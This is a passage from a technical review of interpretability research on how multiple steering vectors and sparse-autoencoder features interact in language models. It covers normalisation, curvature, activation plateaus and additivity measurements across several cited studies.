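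Zhou cites *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) for compositional collapse itself. The paper deals with the side effects of steering vectors on a model's general behaviour. Its method fine-tunes the model to change its output as little as possible when a vector is added, and draws one vector for each small batch of training examples. These side effects are a real problem and might well add up over several vectors, but the training method doesn't test whether they do, or whether they suddenly get worse at some number of vectors.

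*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests feature unions more directly, although it changes prompts and doesn't steer. If SAE features combine simply, the features active for "yellow shovel" should be close to the union of those active for "yellow" and "shovel". In a synthetic dataset with 70 true features, wide enough SAEs behaved this way for pairs. Bolik and colleagues then built 200 sequences of ordinary phrases, adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and counted how many of the features active on the noun alone switched off. They found a substantial mismatch between how people judge the change in meaning and how the set of active features changed, and concluded that features don't combine as a simple union outside idealised settings.

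In this test, expected features switch off after a few adjectives, whereas in Zhou's theory unwanted features switch on because too many directions share the space. The model may represent a shovel differently when it is yellow, or the SAE may have a separate feature for the combination, as Leask and colleagues found with coloured shapes. A TopK SAE can't pass this test even in principle, because its number of active features is fixed and each new one has to displace another.

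### Does capacity grow with width?

Zhou infers from Theorem 11 that the largest workable number of features is γ* times the width n, so doubling the width doubles this maximum. This scaling law can't be used to calculate the maximum for any model without a usable value of γ*, but the maximum could still be proportional to the width for other reasons.

For random directions, doubling the width nearly doubles capacity. At β = 0.5 and δ = 8, the earlier estimate rises from 49 features at n = 4,096 to 92 at n = 8,192, slightly less than double because the dictionary grows too. If the design has to be safe for the worst choice of features, as in Garg and colleagues' analysis, capacity grows roughly with the square root of the width, so doubling the width adds less than 40%. Extra width alone also doesn't help features that share an inactive neighbour.

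Exact proportionality does hold for a less strict measure, the share of inactive features that exceed the threshold. For random directions at strength 1, this share depends only on β and γ. At β = 0.5, it is negligible at γ = 0.01, about 1.3% at 0.05 and about 7% at 0.12. The share rises steadily with γ, so someone has to choose how large a share is acceptable, and that choice depends on how the features affect the output.

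Zhou also claims that the matrix of chosen directions becomes impossible to invert reliably near γ*, which would explain output drift. The formula for random directions puts the ratio between its largest and smallest singular values at

(1 + √γ)/(1 − √γ)

which becomes infinite only at γ = 1. Zhou moves that point to γ* without a derivation. With 500 random directions at n = 4,096, the ratio is 2.1. Squared, to match the condition number that Pan and colleagues use, it is 4.3, while their four activation-difference vectors for a single Llama model had condition numbers above 11. Four closely related vectors can thus be much harder to separate than hundreds of unrelated ones, and a limit stated only in terms of k misses this.

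Zhou uses the same reasoning to explain the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that can come with making a model safer. Each safety vector would use up part of a limited interference budget. However, five vectors add only about 0.001 to the density, while ordinary text in Zhou's own SAE already has about 40 active features, a density of 0.01. Strong steering may well damage a model's abilities, but the strength and direction of the vectors are more likely causes than their number.

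### Chain of thought

Zhou's most ambitious inference is about chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In Zhou's account, a task that needs more than γ*n features at once can't fit in a single residual stream, so geometry would force the model to reason serially. It would split the features into groups and handle one group per step, and writing each step down would clear the stream for the next.

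One stream can hold only a limited amount of readable information, and written steps let a model store some of it elsewhere. But a transformer already has a separate stream for every token of the prompt. A 1,000-token prompt gives it 1,000 streams, and attention can bring information from any of them to the current token for use in a later layer. A task can therefore exceed the capacity of one stream without forcing the model to write anything. The argument would need tasks whose features must all be in the same stream at the same layer, and Zhou doesn't identify any.

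Written steps also allow more computation, since each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers. Zhou acknowledges such algorithmic reasons for serial reasoning and presents the geometric one as an addition. The two explanations make different predictions. If crowding were the cause, wider models of equal depth should need fewer written steps, and chain of thought should help most on tasks with the most active features per token. An SAE could provide the feature counts for such a test, but the preprint includes no experiment on reasoning.

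## How the later layers respond to several added vectors

The calculations so far cover only the layer where the vectors are added. Later layers process their sum, and two vectors at right angles can still change each other's effects there, as in the earlier example of a single ReLU neuron. Several papers offer broader explanations, but most of their experiments used one vector at a time, so applying those explanations to combinations is largely inference.

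### The second-order term

Let F(h) be some output of the model when the stream at the steered layer is h. It could be the logit of one token, which is the token's score before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Let a and b be two steering vectors, already multiplied by their strengths. Their interaction is

F(h + a + b) − F(h + a) − F(h + b) + F(h)

If F is smooth and the added vector v is short, a Taylor expansion gives

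F(h + v) ≈ F(h) + ∇Fᵀv + ½vᵀHv

where ∇F is the gradient of F at h and H is the n × n matrix of its second derivatives. Substituting a, b and a + b for v cancels everything in the interaction except aᵀHb.

The cosine between a and b depends on aᵀb, which doesn't involve H, so a zero cosine guarantees a zero second-order interaction only in special cases, such as when H is a multiple of the identity matrix or a is an eigenvector of H. For example, if F is the product of the German and brevity readings, the two vectors interact even if they are orthogonal. If F is affine, H is zero everywhere, so even vectors with a cosine of 0.9 don't interact.

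The term aᵀHb is also the amount by which b changes the effect of a, because adding b changes the gradient from ∇F to about ∇F + Hb.

Steering vectors are often too long for this approximation. The earlier neuron, ReLU(g + s − 1.5), has no curvature near g = s = 0, but raising both readings to 1 produces an interaction of 0.5. For a smooth F, the exact interaction is the average of aᵀHb over the parallelogram with corners at h, h + a, h + b and h + a + b, so measuring H only at the unsteered activation h can miss most of the interaction.

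### Normalisation

Added vectors interact partly because nearly every current transformer normalizes its residual stream. Before each attention or MLP block, the model rescales a copy of the stream to a fixed length, apart from some learned weights. The longer the stream, the smaller a given component becomes in the copy.

Suppose the original activation h has length 10, and a and b each have length 20 and are at right angles to h and to each other. With a alone, the stream has length √(10² + 20²) = 22.4. After rescaling to length 1, its component along a is 20/22.4 = 0.89. With both vectors, the stream has length 30, and each vector's component falls to 20/30 = 0.67. The component along h falls from 1 without steering to 0.45 with one vector and 0.33 with two, so the blocks also receive a weaker signal about the conversation.

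The loss depends on how long the vectors are compared with the activation:

| Length of each added vector | Component alone | Component with both | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 25% |

Raising the strengths doesn't restore each vector's original effect. When two orthogonal vectors both have length 40, each has a component of 0.70, and the original activation's component falls to 0.17. The components of two orthogonal vectors of equal length can't exceed 0.71 each. With five vectors of length 20, each has a component of 0.44.

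In this example, h, a and b are all orthogonal, so aᵀHb at the unsteered activation is exactly zero for any linear readout of the rescaled stream, and the whole loss comes from higher-order terms. If b also points partly along h, a second-order term appears.

The residual stream keeps both vectors at full length, but every block and the output layer take as input a normalized copy in which the vectors are shorter. Whether this matters in practice depends on how far each component exceeds the level needed for its effect. If a component of 0.5 is enough to make the reply German, the reply will still be in German when the component falls from 0.89 to 0.67.

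### Curvature

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated H for real steering vectors. Their F is a loss, −ln p(y), where y is a first token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They show that H splits into two parts. Applied to a pair of vectors, the split gives

aᵀHb = (Ja)ᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)(Jb) + Σ (∂loss/∂zⱼ) aᵀHⱼb

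where J contains the first derivatives of all the logits, p is the list of next-token probabilities, and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of logit zⱼ.

The first part is the covariance between the logit changes caused by a and those caused by b, with each token weighted by its probability. It comes from the softmax, and would be there even if every layer after the steered one were linear. For example, a model might have only two possible first tokens, one German and one English, each with a probability of 50%. If two vectors each raise the German logit by 1, either one alone raises the log-probability of German by 0.38, but together they raise it by 0.57 instead of 0.76, even though their effects on the logits add exactly. The second part contains the curvature of the later layers.

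Azizi and colleagues expect the first part to dominate. If they are right, much of any interaction measured in log-probabilities has little to do with how the layers combine the two vectors, so anyone studying the layers should also look at logits.

They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours at three layers each, making 36 conditions. In every condition, the largest eigenvalue of H was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest one they found, although this ratio depends on how long the search for eigenvalues runs. In one condition, it rose from 766 to 1,488 when they quadrupled the number of iterations. They call the 15 directions with the largest eigenvalues "sharp". Only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lay along these directions.

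A small component along a sharp direction can still cause most of the interaction between two vectors. Suppose the sharp direction has a curvature of 1,000 and all the others have 1. Suppose also that a and b are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and that each has 4% of its squared length along the sharp direction, with the same sign. Their interaction is then 1,000 × 0.04 − 0.04, or about 40, compared with 1 for two identical vectors of length 1 with no sharp component.

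Removing the sharp component from a single steering vector improved the generated text in all 25 conditions that Azizi and colleagues tested, which is evidence that sharp directions matter. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests had lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%. Without its sharp component, the vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%.

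A second finding is that steering along only the sharp component went wrong on more than half the prompts in every condition, with rates from 53% to 100%. This finding is weaker than it looks because random directions also went wrong on 60% to 86% of prompts in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for the sharp component are no higher than 86%. Azizi and colleagues count a prompt as wrong when the target token ends up less likely than its opposite, which may already be true without steering.

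All these experiments steer with one vector at a time, so nobody has shown that pairs interact through shared sharp components. H is also an average over prompts. If a and b reinforce each other on half the prompts and weaken each other on the rest, aᵀHb can be close to zero even though they interact on every prompt.

### The cylindrical account

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They still assume that each concept has a fixed direction, but they allow the directions to overlap. They work in an idealised space where each point corresponds to one output.

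For a given prompt, let w be the vector from the original activation to the activation for a fluent reply that expresses the target concept. w is a sum of contributions from many concepts, and its direction is the axis of the cylinder. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. Because the contributions add up to w, the perpendicular parts must cancel in any model.

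A real steering vector, averaged over many prompts, doesn't point exactly along w. Gao and colleagues claim that its sideways part determines how easily the concept appears. They reduce the sideways directions to a plane that differs for each prompt. One direction in the plane comes from the target concept and the other from the main variation among the remaining concepts. The sideways push helps the concept appear in sectors of the plane where the target's contribution outweighs the combined contribution of the others, and delays or suppresses it elsewhere in the plane.

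They also prove that nobody can reliably work out the favourable sector from w and the steering vector alone, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same w when there are more concepts than dimensions. The proof doesn't rule out finding the sector by running the model on the prompt.

The experiments used 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one, Gao and colleagues gradually shrank the sideways part of the steering vector. When that part was larger, the concept appeared at a lower steering strength, but the text also broke down at a lower strength. This fits the theory, but shrinking the sideways part also shortens the whole vector at any given strength, and a shorter vector would be expected to express the concept less and disrupt the text less.

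Another experiment took pairs of prompts for the same concept and tested whether pairs with more similar values of w also required more similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero, so similar values of w don't predict similar steering behaviour. The theory requires this, but noise alone would also produce it. More direct support comes from optimising vectors for a single prompt and mapping the loss around them. High-loss and low-loss sectors stayed in roughly the same places as the steering strength increased.

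Gao and colleagues don't combine concepts, but their theory implies that the interaction between two concepts would depend on the prompt. A brevity vector, for example, is mostly perpendicular to the German axis for a given prompt. On some prompts it would move the activation into a sector that makes German easier to produce, and on others into one that makes it harder. The interaction could therefore be small on average across many prompts even if individual replies vary a great deal.

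### How one feature's effect changes with context

The effect of a single SAE feature also depends on the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual layer 12 features of Gemma-2-2B from the SAE's reconstruction, each in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded the change in every logit. Removing feature j always changes the activation along its decoder direction dⱼ, so any variation in the direction of the logit change must arise in the later layers.

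One set of features helps the model recall which country a city is in. The table classifies those with at least eight usable contexts. The third type of SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

| SAE type | Features | One consistent direction | Low-dimensional structure | Diffuse or no defined pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) | 6,620 (86%) |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) | 718 (62%) |
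| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) | 1,211 (69%) |

Where the effects had a low-dimensional structure, it usually covered several directions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might favour a different country in one sentence and a different language in another. Most features had effects too scattered to fit any of the patterns the researchers tested.

Features for copying, looking up labels and applying rules from the prompt were even less consistent. Only three of 239 selections had a single direction. A feature that helps copy the next word affects "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so adding it can't favour any fixed word. Even so, removing nine of these features together from a TopK SAE lowered accuracy on a label-matching task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similar random sets left it at 93.6% on average.

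This variation makes interaction more plausible, because adding b also changes the context in which a acts. It doesn't prove interaction, though. Two prompts can differ in every token, and attention carries information between tokens, so a feature's effect could change from prompt to prompt even if the effects of a and b added up perfectly within each one. Like Gerasimov and colleagues' test, the experiment removes features instead of adding them at steering strength, and it covers one layer of one small model.

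### A separate code for combinations

In the accounts so far, the interaction arises in the layers after the intervention. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that part of the interaction is already present in the activation. In this view, a network encodes both which features are present (their identity) and how they combine (their integration), and an ordinary SAE captures only identity. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis."

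If that is right, a prompt asking for a short German answer would produce an activation with one part for German, one for brevity and a third for their combination. Adding the German and brevity vectors would leave out the third part, even at low strengths.

Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's errors from its feature activations. The prediction has a linear part and a nonlinear part, which uses products of pairs of activations:

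Σ (uᵢ ⊙ uⱼ) zᵢzⱼ

where the sum runs over pairs, uᵢ is a learned list of numbers for feature i, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Together, the two parts reduced the SAE's error by 23.4%. The linear part contributed 95.5% of the correction and the products only 4.5%.

Training everything at once gave a similar result. Claflin measured how much the model's predictions changed when reconstructions replaced the real activations. The linear part reduced this distortion by 50.9%, and both parts together reduced it by 51.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from describing the activation better with weighted sums, which doesn't require a separate code for combinations.

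Claflin also reports a significant interaction between formality and emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). The test changed the strength of one integration feature and compared the effect on four lists of words, such as formal and unemotional or casual and emotional. It did not add both a formality vector and an emotion vector. The feature was the most sensitive of 7,500 to these categories, so a p-value of 0.027 is weak support unless the result holds in new data.

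### Activation plateaus

The second-order formula and normalisation account for gradual changes in a model's response, but the response can also be abrupt. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them towards random directions without changing their length. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed immediately. They called the flat region around a real activation a plateau.

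Heimersheim and Mendel suggested error correction as the cause of the plateaus. A random push raises many inactive features a little, and the model might suppress each small error. A push towards another real activation raises fewer features, but each by more, so it should pass the correction threshold sooner. It did in their data, but according to a later note on the post, a poor choice of baseline may explain much of this difference. They also warned that the plateaus might have a trivial explanation, since a model can behave strangely on activations that don't normally occur.

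Later work confirmed that the plateaus exist, but did not confirm the whole explanation for them. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes hardly affect the output, although the output is highly sensitive to changes at the boundaries. The regions became clearer with more training and in larger models, and similar prompts tended to fall in the same region. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, describe how moving gradually from one input's activation to another's can have little effect for most of the way, then a large effect all at once.

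*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from SAE features have less pronounced plateaus around them than real activations do. Steering by adding several decoder directions to a real activation also makes it partly artificial, so the result may be less protected against small errors.

The most relevant test for combinations comes from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions, after making the directions orthogonal, and recorded how far they could go before leaving the plateau. If x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the two pushes, each divided by the size that breaks the plateau alone, their model puts the boundary at

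x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the combined length of the pushes matters, once each is scaled this way. With a larger p, the model tolerates mixtures better than single directions, as expected if it corrects each feature separately. As p approaches infinity, each push could reach its own breaking point regardless of the other.

For a wealth direction and a gender direction in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40. Directions made from contrasting prompts had an average p of about 2.3 across six models, while random directions had a p of about 2. SAE decoder directions fell in between.

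The difference between p = 2.40 and p = 2 is detectable but has little practical effect on pairs. Two equal pushes leave the plateau when each reaches 75% of its own breaking point at p = 2.40, compared with 71% at p = 2. Two pushes at 80% each have little effect alone but cross the boundary together. So the later layers don't correct the two vectors separately enough to keep them from interacting. The estimate of 2.40 may be too low, however, because p moved towards 2 in a toy network when the test directions didn't quite match the true features.

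Crossing the boundary isn't necessarily bad, since steering has to change the output. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered with the wealth and gender directions together, the model wrote feminine-coded texts about poverty.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) develop the idea into an account of steering. They passed circles of activations through several layers and measured where the layers pulled neighbouring points together or pushed them apart. Real activations lay in separate basins with stretched regions between them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin and those from compliant replies in another. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

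English had a much larger basin than Chinese or Greek. When Finlayson and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each activation to move it into the Chinese basin, the model produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than with a fixed strength, but only 4% more Chinese tokens.

It is unclear where the activation ends up when two vectors are added. There may be a basin for German replies and another for short replies, but none for short German replies. Later layers might then pull the activation into one of the two basins, and the reply would lose one property entirely instead of expressing both more weakly. Finlayson and colleagues tested only single properties, so this remains a prediction. The basins provide some of the correction that Zhou's reset hypothesis depends on, but steering works by overcoming that correction.

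### Telling the accounts apart

Several of these accounts can be true at once, since normalisation is part of the architecture and every smooth function has second derivatives. The specific claim in the curvature account is that a few directions cause most of the instability. The accounts still predict different results from adding two vectors.

| Account | What a practitioner would observe |
|---|---|
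| Normalisation | Both properties weaken gradually on all prompts, and a random vector of the same length does about as much damage as the second steering vector |
| Curvature | Some orthogonal pairs interact strongly, and removing a small sharp component from each vector removes most of the interaction |
| Cylindrical | The second vector helps the first on some prompts and hinders it on others |
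| Context-dependent effects | Each vector favours different words on different prompts, even when used alone |
| Separate integration code | A vector made from short German replies works better than the sum of a German vector and a brevity vector |
| Plateaus | Little happens up to some strength, then the output changes abruptly, and adding a second vector lowers the strength at which this happens |

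How quickly an interaction shrinks as the vectors are weakened also helps to distinguish its possible causes. If a and b are short compared with the activation, halving both reduces a second-order interaction to a quarter, and an interaction caused by normalisation with orthogonal vectors to an eighth. If the interaction comes from crossing the edge of a plateau, halving the strengths can remove it almost entirely. For long vectors, the difference between the first two disappears. In the normalisation example, halving the lengths from 20 to 10 reduces the interaction only from 0.23 to 0.13.

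The random-vector control is the easiest to run. For the answer about vaccines, it keeps the German vector and replaces the brevity vector with several random vectors of the same length, each orthogonal to the German vector and to the activation. If the German gets worse by as much as it did with the brevity vector, the length of the sum is the likely problem. If the German stays correct, the problem is the direction of the brevity vector, and the next step is to check whether that vector makes the German worse on every prompt or only on some.

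## Measuring whether feature effects add up

To measure how two vectors interact, one can run the model with neither, with each alone, and with both. But sixteen features have 65,536 possible combinations, and one feature may reinforce another in some of them and weaken it in others. Ma and colleagues summarise these interactions in one number, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). They record behavioural scores for random combinations of the features and find the sum of single-feature effects that best fits the scores. The SAR is the share of the variation in scores that this sum leaves unexplained.

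### The procedure

1. Choose a prompt, a layer and a token position, and take the k features that are most active there.
2. Toss a fair coin for each feature to decide whether it stays. Subtract the contribution zᵢdᵢ of every feature that doesn't. Leave the rest of the activation alone, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
3. Run the remaining layers and record a score F(S), where S is the set of features that stayed. The score might be the difference between two logits.
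4. Repeat this for several hundred random subsets.
5. On some of the subsets, fit a constant plus one fixed effect per feature by least squares.
6. Predict the scores of the other subsets, and divide the mean squared error by the variance of those scores.

The result is the first-order residual. A value of 0 means that single-feature effects predict the score perfectly, and 1 means that they do no better than guessing the average every time. The pairwise residual comes from repeating the last two steps with an extra term for each pair of features that applies only when both stay. The procedure also works for steering, with S as the set of vectors added.

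### A case with two features

Suppose the score is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one and 1.2 with both. Across the four cases, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.22. Each feature raises the score by 1 when the other is absent and by 0.2 when the other is present, so its average effect is 0.6.

| Features present | Score | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
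| First only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |

The mean squared error is 0.04, so the first-order residual is 0.04/0.22, or 0.18.

Testing each feature alone would give a much worse prediction. Each feature alone raises the score by 1, so the prediction for both together is 2, which is off by 0.8. The mean squared error is 0.16, or 73% of the variance. A low residual therefore means that some additive description works, but not that testing features one at a time will find it.

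In an earlier study of image classifiers, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) found a similar gap. They removed random sets of components, such as convolution filters, and fitted one effect to each component. In one network, the sums of these effects had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured results of removing new sets. The correlation was only 0.34 when they measured the effects by removing one component at a time.

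### How interactions make up the residual

Let uᵢ be +1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is absent. The four scores in the example are then

F = 0.8 + 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ − 0.2u₁u₂

Any score has an exact expansion of this kind, with a coefficient c_B for each group B of features. When independent fair coins decide which features stay, the products of the u's are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The variance of the score is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, here 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.22. The best additive fit contains the constant and the single-feature terms, so what it misses is exactly the rest:

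first-order residual = (sum of c_B² over groups of two or more) / variance

The pairwise residual has the same form, but its sum covers only groups of three or more features. Ma and colleagues also prove that c_B is the group's average interaction divided by 2 once for each feature in the group. The interaction of the pair in the example is 1.2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.8, and dividing by 4 gives c_B = −0.2. If features stay with probability p instead of ½, each factor of ½ becomes √(p(1 − p)).

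With more than two features, we take the signed average of a pair's interaction over every combination of the other features being present or absent, so positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose two features have an interaction of +0.8 without a third feature and −0.8 with it. Their average interaction is 0, so a pair term can't capture the effect. The three-way interaction is −1.6, which gives a coefficient of −0.2 and the same 0.04 of variance, but at third order.

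If a score is affine over the tested states, the residual is zero, because each feature adds a fixed amount whatever else is present. Ma and colleagues used such scores as a control and found residuals below 2 × 10⁻¹³. However, a zero residual doesn't imply that the score is affine. For example, if F = a² + b², and one feature changes only a while the other changes only b, the residual is zero even though F is curved. Each feature has only two states in the test, so a single number describes its effect, but that number could be quite different at another strength.

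A second theorem bounds ranking errors, which matter when someone wants to find the best combination. If an approximation puts two subsets in the wrong order, its error on the difference between their scores must be at least as large as the true difference. Ma and colleagues define an ordering error that weights each mistake by the squared difference in score. It is 1 if every pair of subsets is in the wrong order and about ½ for random guessing. They prove that the best fit of a given interaction order has an ordering error no larger than its residual. A residual above ½ therefore doesn't guarantee a ranking better than random guessing. Even below ½, the ranking can be much better than the bound guarantees. In the two-feature example, the residual is 0.18 but the additive fit's ordering error is 0.

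### Removing features already present

The main experiments removed features at layer 22 of Gemma-3 4B, layer 24 of Mistral-7B and layer 21 of Llama-3.1 8B. Each model was tested on six behaviours, giving 18 settings. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the k = 16 most active features and drew 384 subsets of them, using 256 for fitting and 128 for testing. The score was a logit or a difference between logits. Across 1,000 prompts per setting, the median first-order residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the sum of the features' individual effects explained more than 90% of the variation in the score for the typical prompt.

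That might be true of any way of dividing up the activation. To test this, Ma and colleagues randomly rotated the 16 contributions into 16 mixtures that span the same subspace and have the same total. Removing random subsets of mixtures changes the activation by the same average amount as removing random subsets of features, and the changes have the same spread in every direction. The table gives median first-order residuals over 100 prompts, with learned features before the slash and mixtures after it.

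| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.022 / 0.120 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
| Identifying an indirect object | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
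| Comparing numbers | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

The learned features had a lower median residual than the rotations in all 18 settings. The largest gaps were in Mistral, where the median residual for subject–verb agreement was 0.0218 for the learned features and 0.1196 for the rotations. There was almost no difference when Mistral compared numbers, and the learned features had a lower residual than the typical rotation on only 54% of those prompts.

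The curvature matrix H from the analysis of the later layers helps explain the gap. If the score is roughly quadratic, the pair terms depend on how H links one contribution to another. The curvature of a piece with itself causes no interaction, because a piece that is either present or absent has only one effect. Rotation redistributes the squared curvature among the 16 pieces without changing its total, and the learned features seem to keep more of the curvature within single features than the rotated pieces do.

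Differences in size could explain part of this. If one feature's contribution is much longer than the others, most of the curvature belongs to that feature. Rotation spreads it over all 16 mixtures, which then interact. Ma and colleagues varied how often they keep features and how much of each contribution they remove, but neither control equalises the sizes.

The main results come from fairly late layers, with little of the model left to run. At the earliest layers tested in the same three models, residuals for copying, fact recall and indirect objects were between 0.11 and 0.28. They fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons; the exception was copying in Llama, which rose from 0.20 at layer 8 to 0.26 at layer 27. Residuals for the rotated mixtures also fell in eight of nine, so having less computation left probably explains part of the trend. Steering at an early layer is therefore likely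 to produce more interaction than the table suggests.

Across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often the additive model got the direction of a change wrong, so a more accurate SAE isn't necessarily more additive. The first-order residual had higher correlations (0.27 to 0.43), but it has an advantage because it comes from the same held-out predictions.

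### Adding pairs

Pair terms improved the predictions in every setting. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores on held-out subsets, rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. When Ma and colleagues used each model to pick the highest-scoring subset, the loss from a wrong choice fell from 2.7% of the range of scores to 0.5%. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms gave worse rankings in all 18 settings, so the gain doesn't come just from having more coefficients.

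The pairwise model needs more data, since it has 137 coefficients and the additive model has 17. With 160 fitting subsets, pairs improved the ranking in only nine of the 18 settings, and it took 224 to improve it in all of them. Fitting noise also inflates the residual. Least-squares theory predicts that held-out error exceeds the error of the ideal fit by a factor of about

1 + q/(N − q − 1)

for q coefficients and N fitting subsets. This closely matches the decline that Ma and colleagues report in the average pairwise residual, from 0.031 at 160 subsets to 0.009 at 256. At 256 the factor is still 2.2, so the variation that pairs really leave unexplained is probably nearer 0.004.

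### The steering test

Feature effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues applied the same method to steering. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) had selected the SAE feature in each layer of Llama-3.1 8B whose activation correlated most with correct answers, and set its strength to its average activation on correctly answered questions. Ma and colleagues took 16 of these features for MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten answer options. They measured accuracy for 1,024 combinations on 100 questions from each of 14 subjects, and used half the combinations for fitting.

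| Model of the joint effect | Residual | Rank fidelity | Ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.642 | 0.587 | 0.144 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.061 |

Single effects left almost two-thirds of the variation in overall accuracy unexplained. Correcting for fitting noise with the same formula would lower the unexplained share to about 0.62 for single effects alone and 0.28 with pairs added, so pairs may explain more than half of the variation that single effects do not.

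The first-order residual varied widely by subject. It was 0.22 in engineering but 0.92 in chemistry. Adding pairwise terms reduced the chemistry residual to 0.57 but raised the residual in economics, law, mathematics, physics and psychology. These increases must come from estimation error, because the ideal pairwise fit includes every term in the additive one and so can't be worse. With 512 fitting combinations, the pairwise terms have to explain roughly a quarter of the remaining variation before they improve held-out predictions.

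The scores for single subjects are also coarse. In tests by Cho and colleagues, steering with a feature in each of 31 layers raised MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 32.1% to 34.7%. In a subject with 100 questions, a change of that size is two or three answers, so a few changed answers could account for much of the variation.

### Why the two tests disagree

It would be easy to conclude that removal is additive and addition isn't, but the operation alone can't explain the difference. The two-feature example can be read in either direction. Starting from neither feature, the single effects add up to 2, more than the joint effect of 1.2. Starting from both, removing either costs 0.2, and these costs add up to 0.4, less than the joint cost of 1.2. The four scores are the same, and so is the residual. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

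| | Removal | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The 16 most active on each prompt | The same 16 on every question |
| Place | One layer and one token position | 16 layers between 12 and 30 |
| Score | A logit or logit difference | Accuracy over many questions |
| Summary | Median of the residuals for single prompts | One residual for the average over questions |

Scoring by accuracy could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 0.5 logits, and two vectors each raise the right answer by 0.3. Their effects on the logits add exactly, but accuracy is 0 with neither vector, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both, which gives a first-order residual of one third. Averaging over many questions should smooth out such jumps, but the overall residual (0.64) is about the same as the average over the 14 subjects (0.63), so jumps on single questions may not fully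 explain the gap. Averaging can also cancel single effects that differ between subjects, which would raise the residual again.

The choice of features could matter as much. Many of the 16 steering features have related labels, such as dates, amounts of money, numerical values and code. If several of them help in the same way, each adds less once the others are present. Cho and colleagues suggest making the directions orthogonal to reduce "redundant amplification across layers". The signs of the fitted pair terms would help to test this, because they should be mostly negative if the features are redundant.

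Removal can also be far from additive when the parts are related. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed 11 attention heads from GPT-2 small, including backup heads that take over when the primary ones are missing. Removing them together lowered the score by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding their individual effects, while the effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. The combined effect of removing related parts can also be smaller than the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes 20 pairs of SAE features from the same biological pathways. Removing both features of a pair always had less effect than the sum of the single removals, with a median ratio of 0.74.

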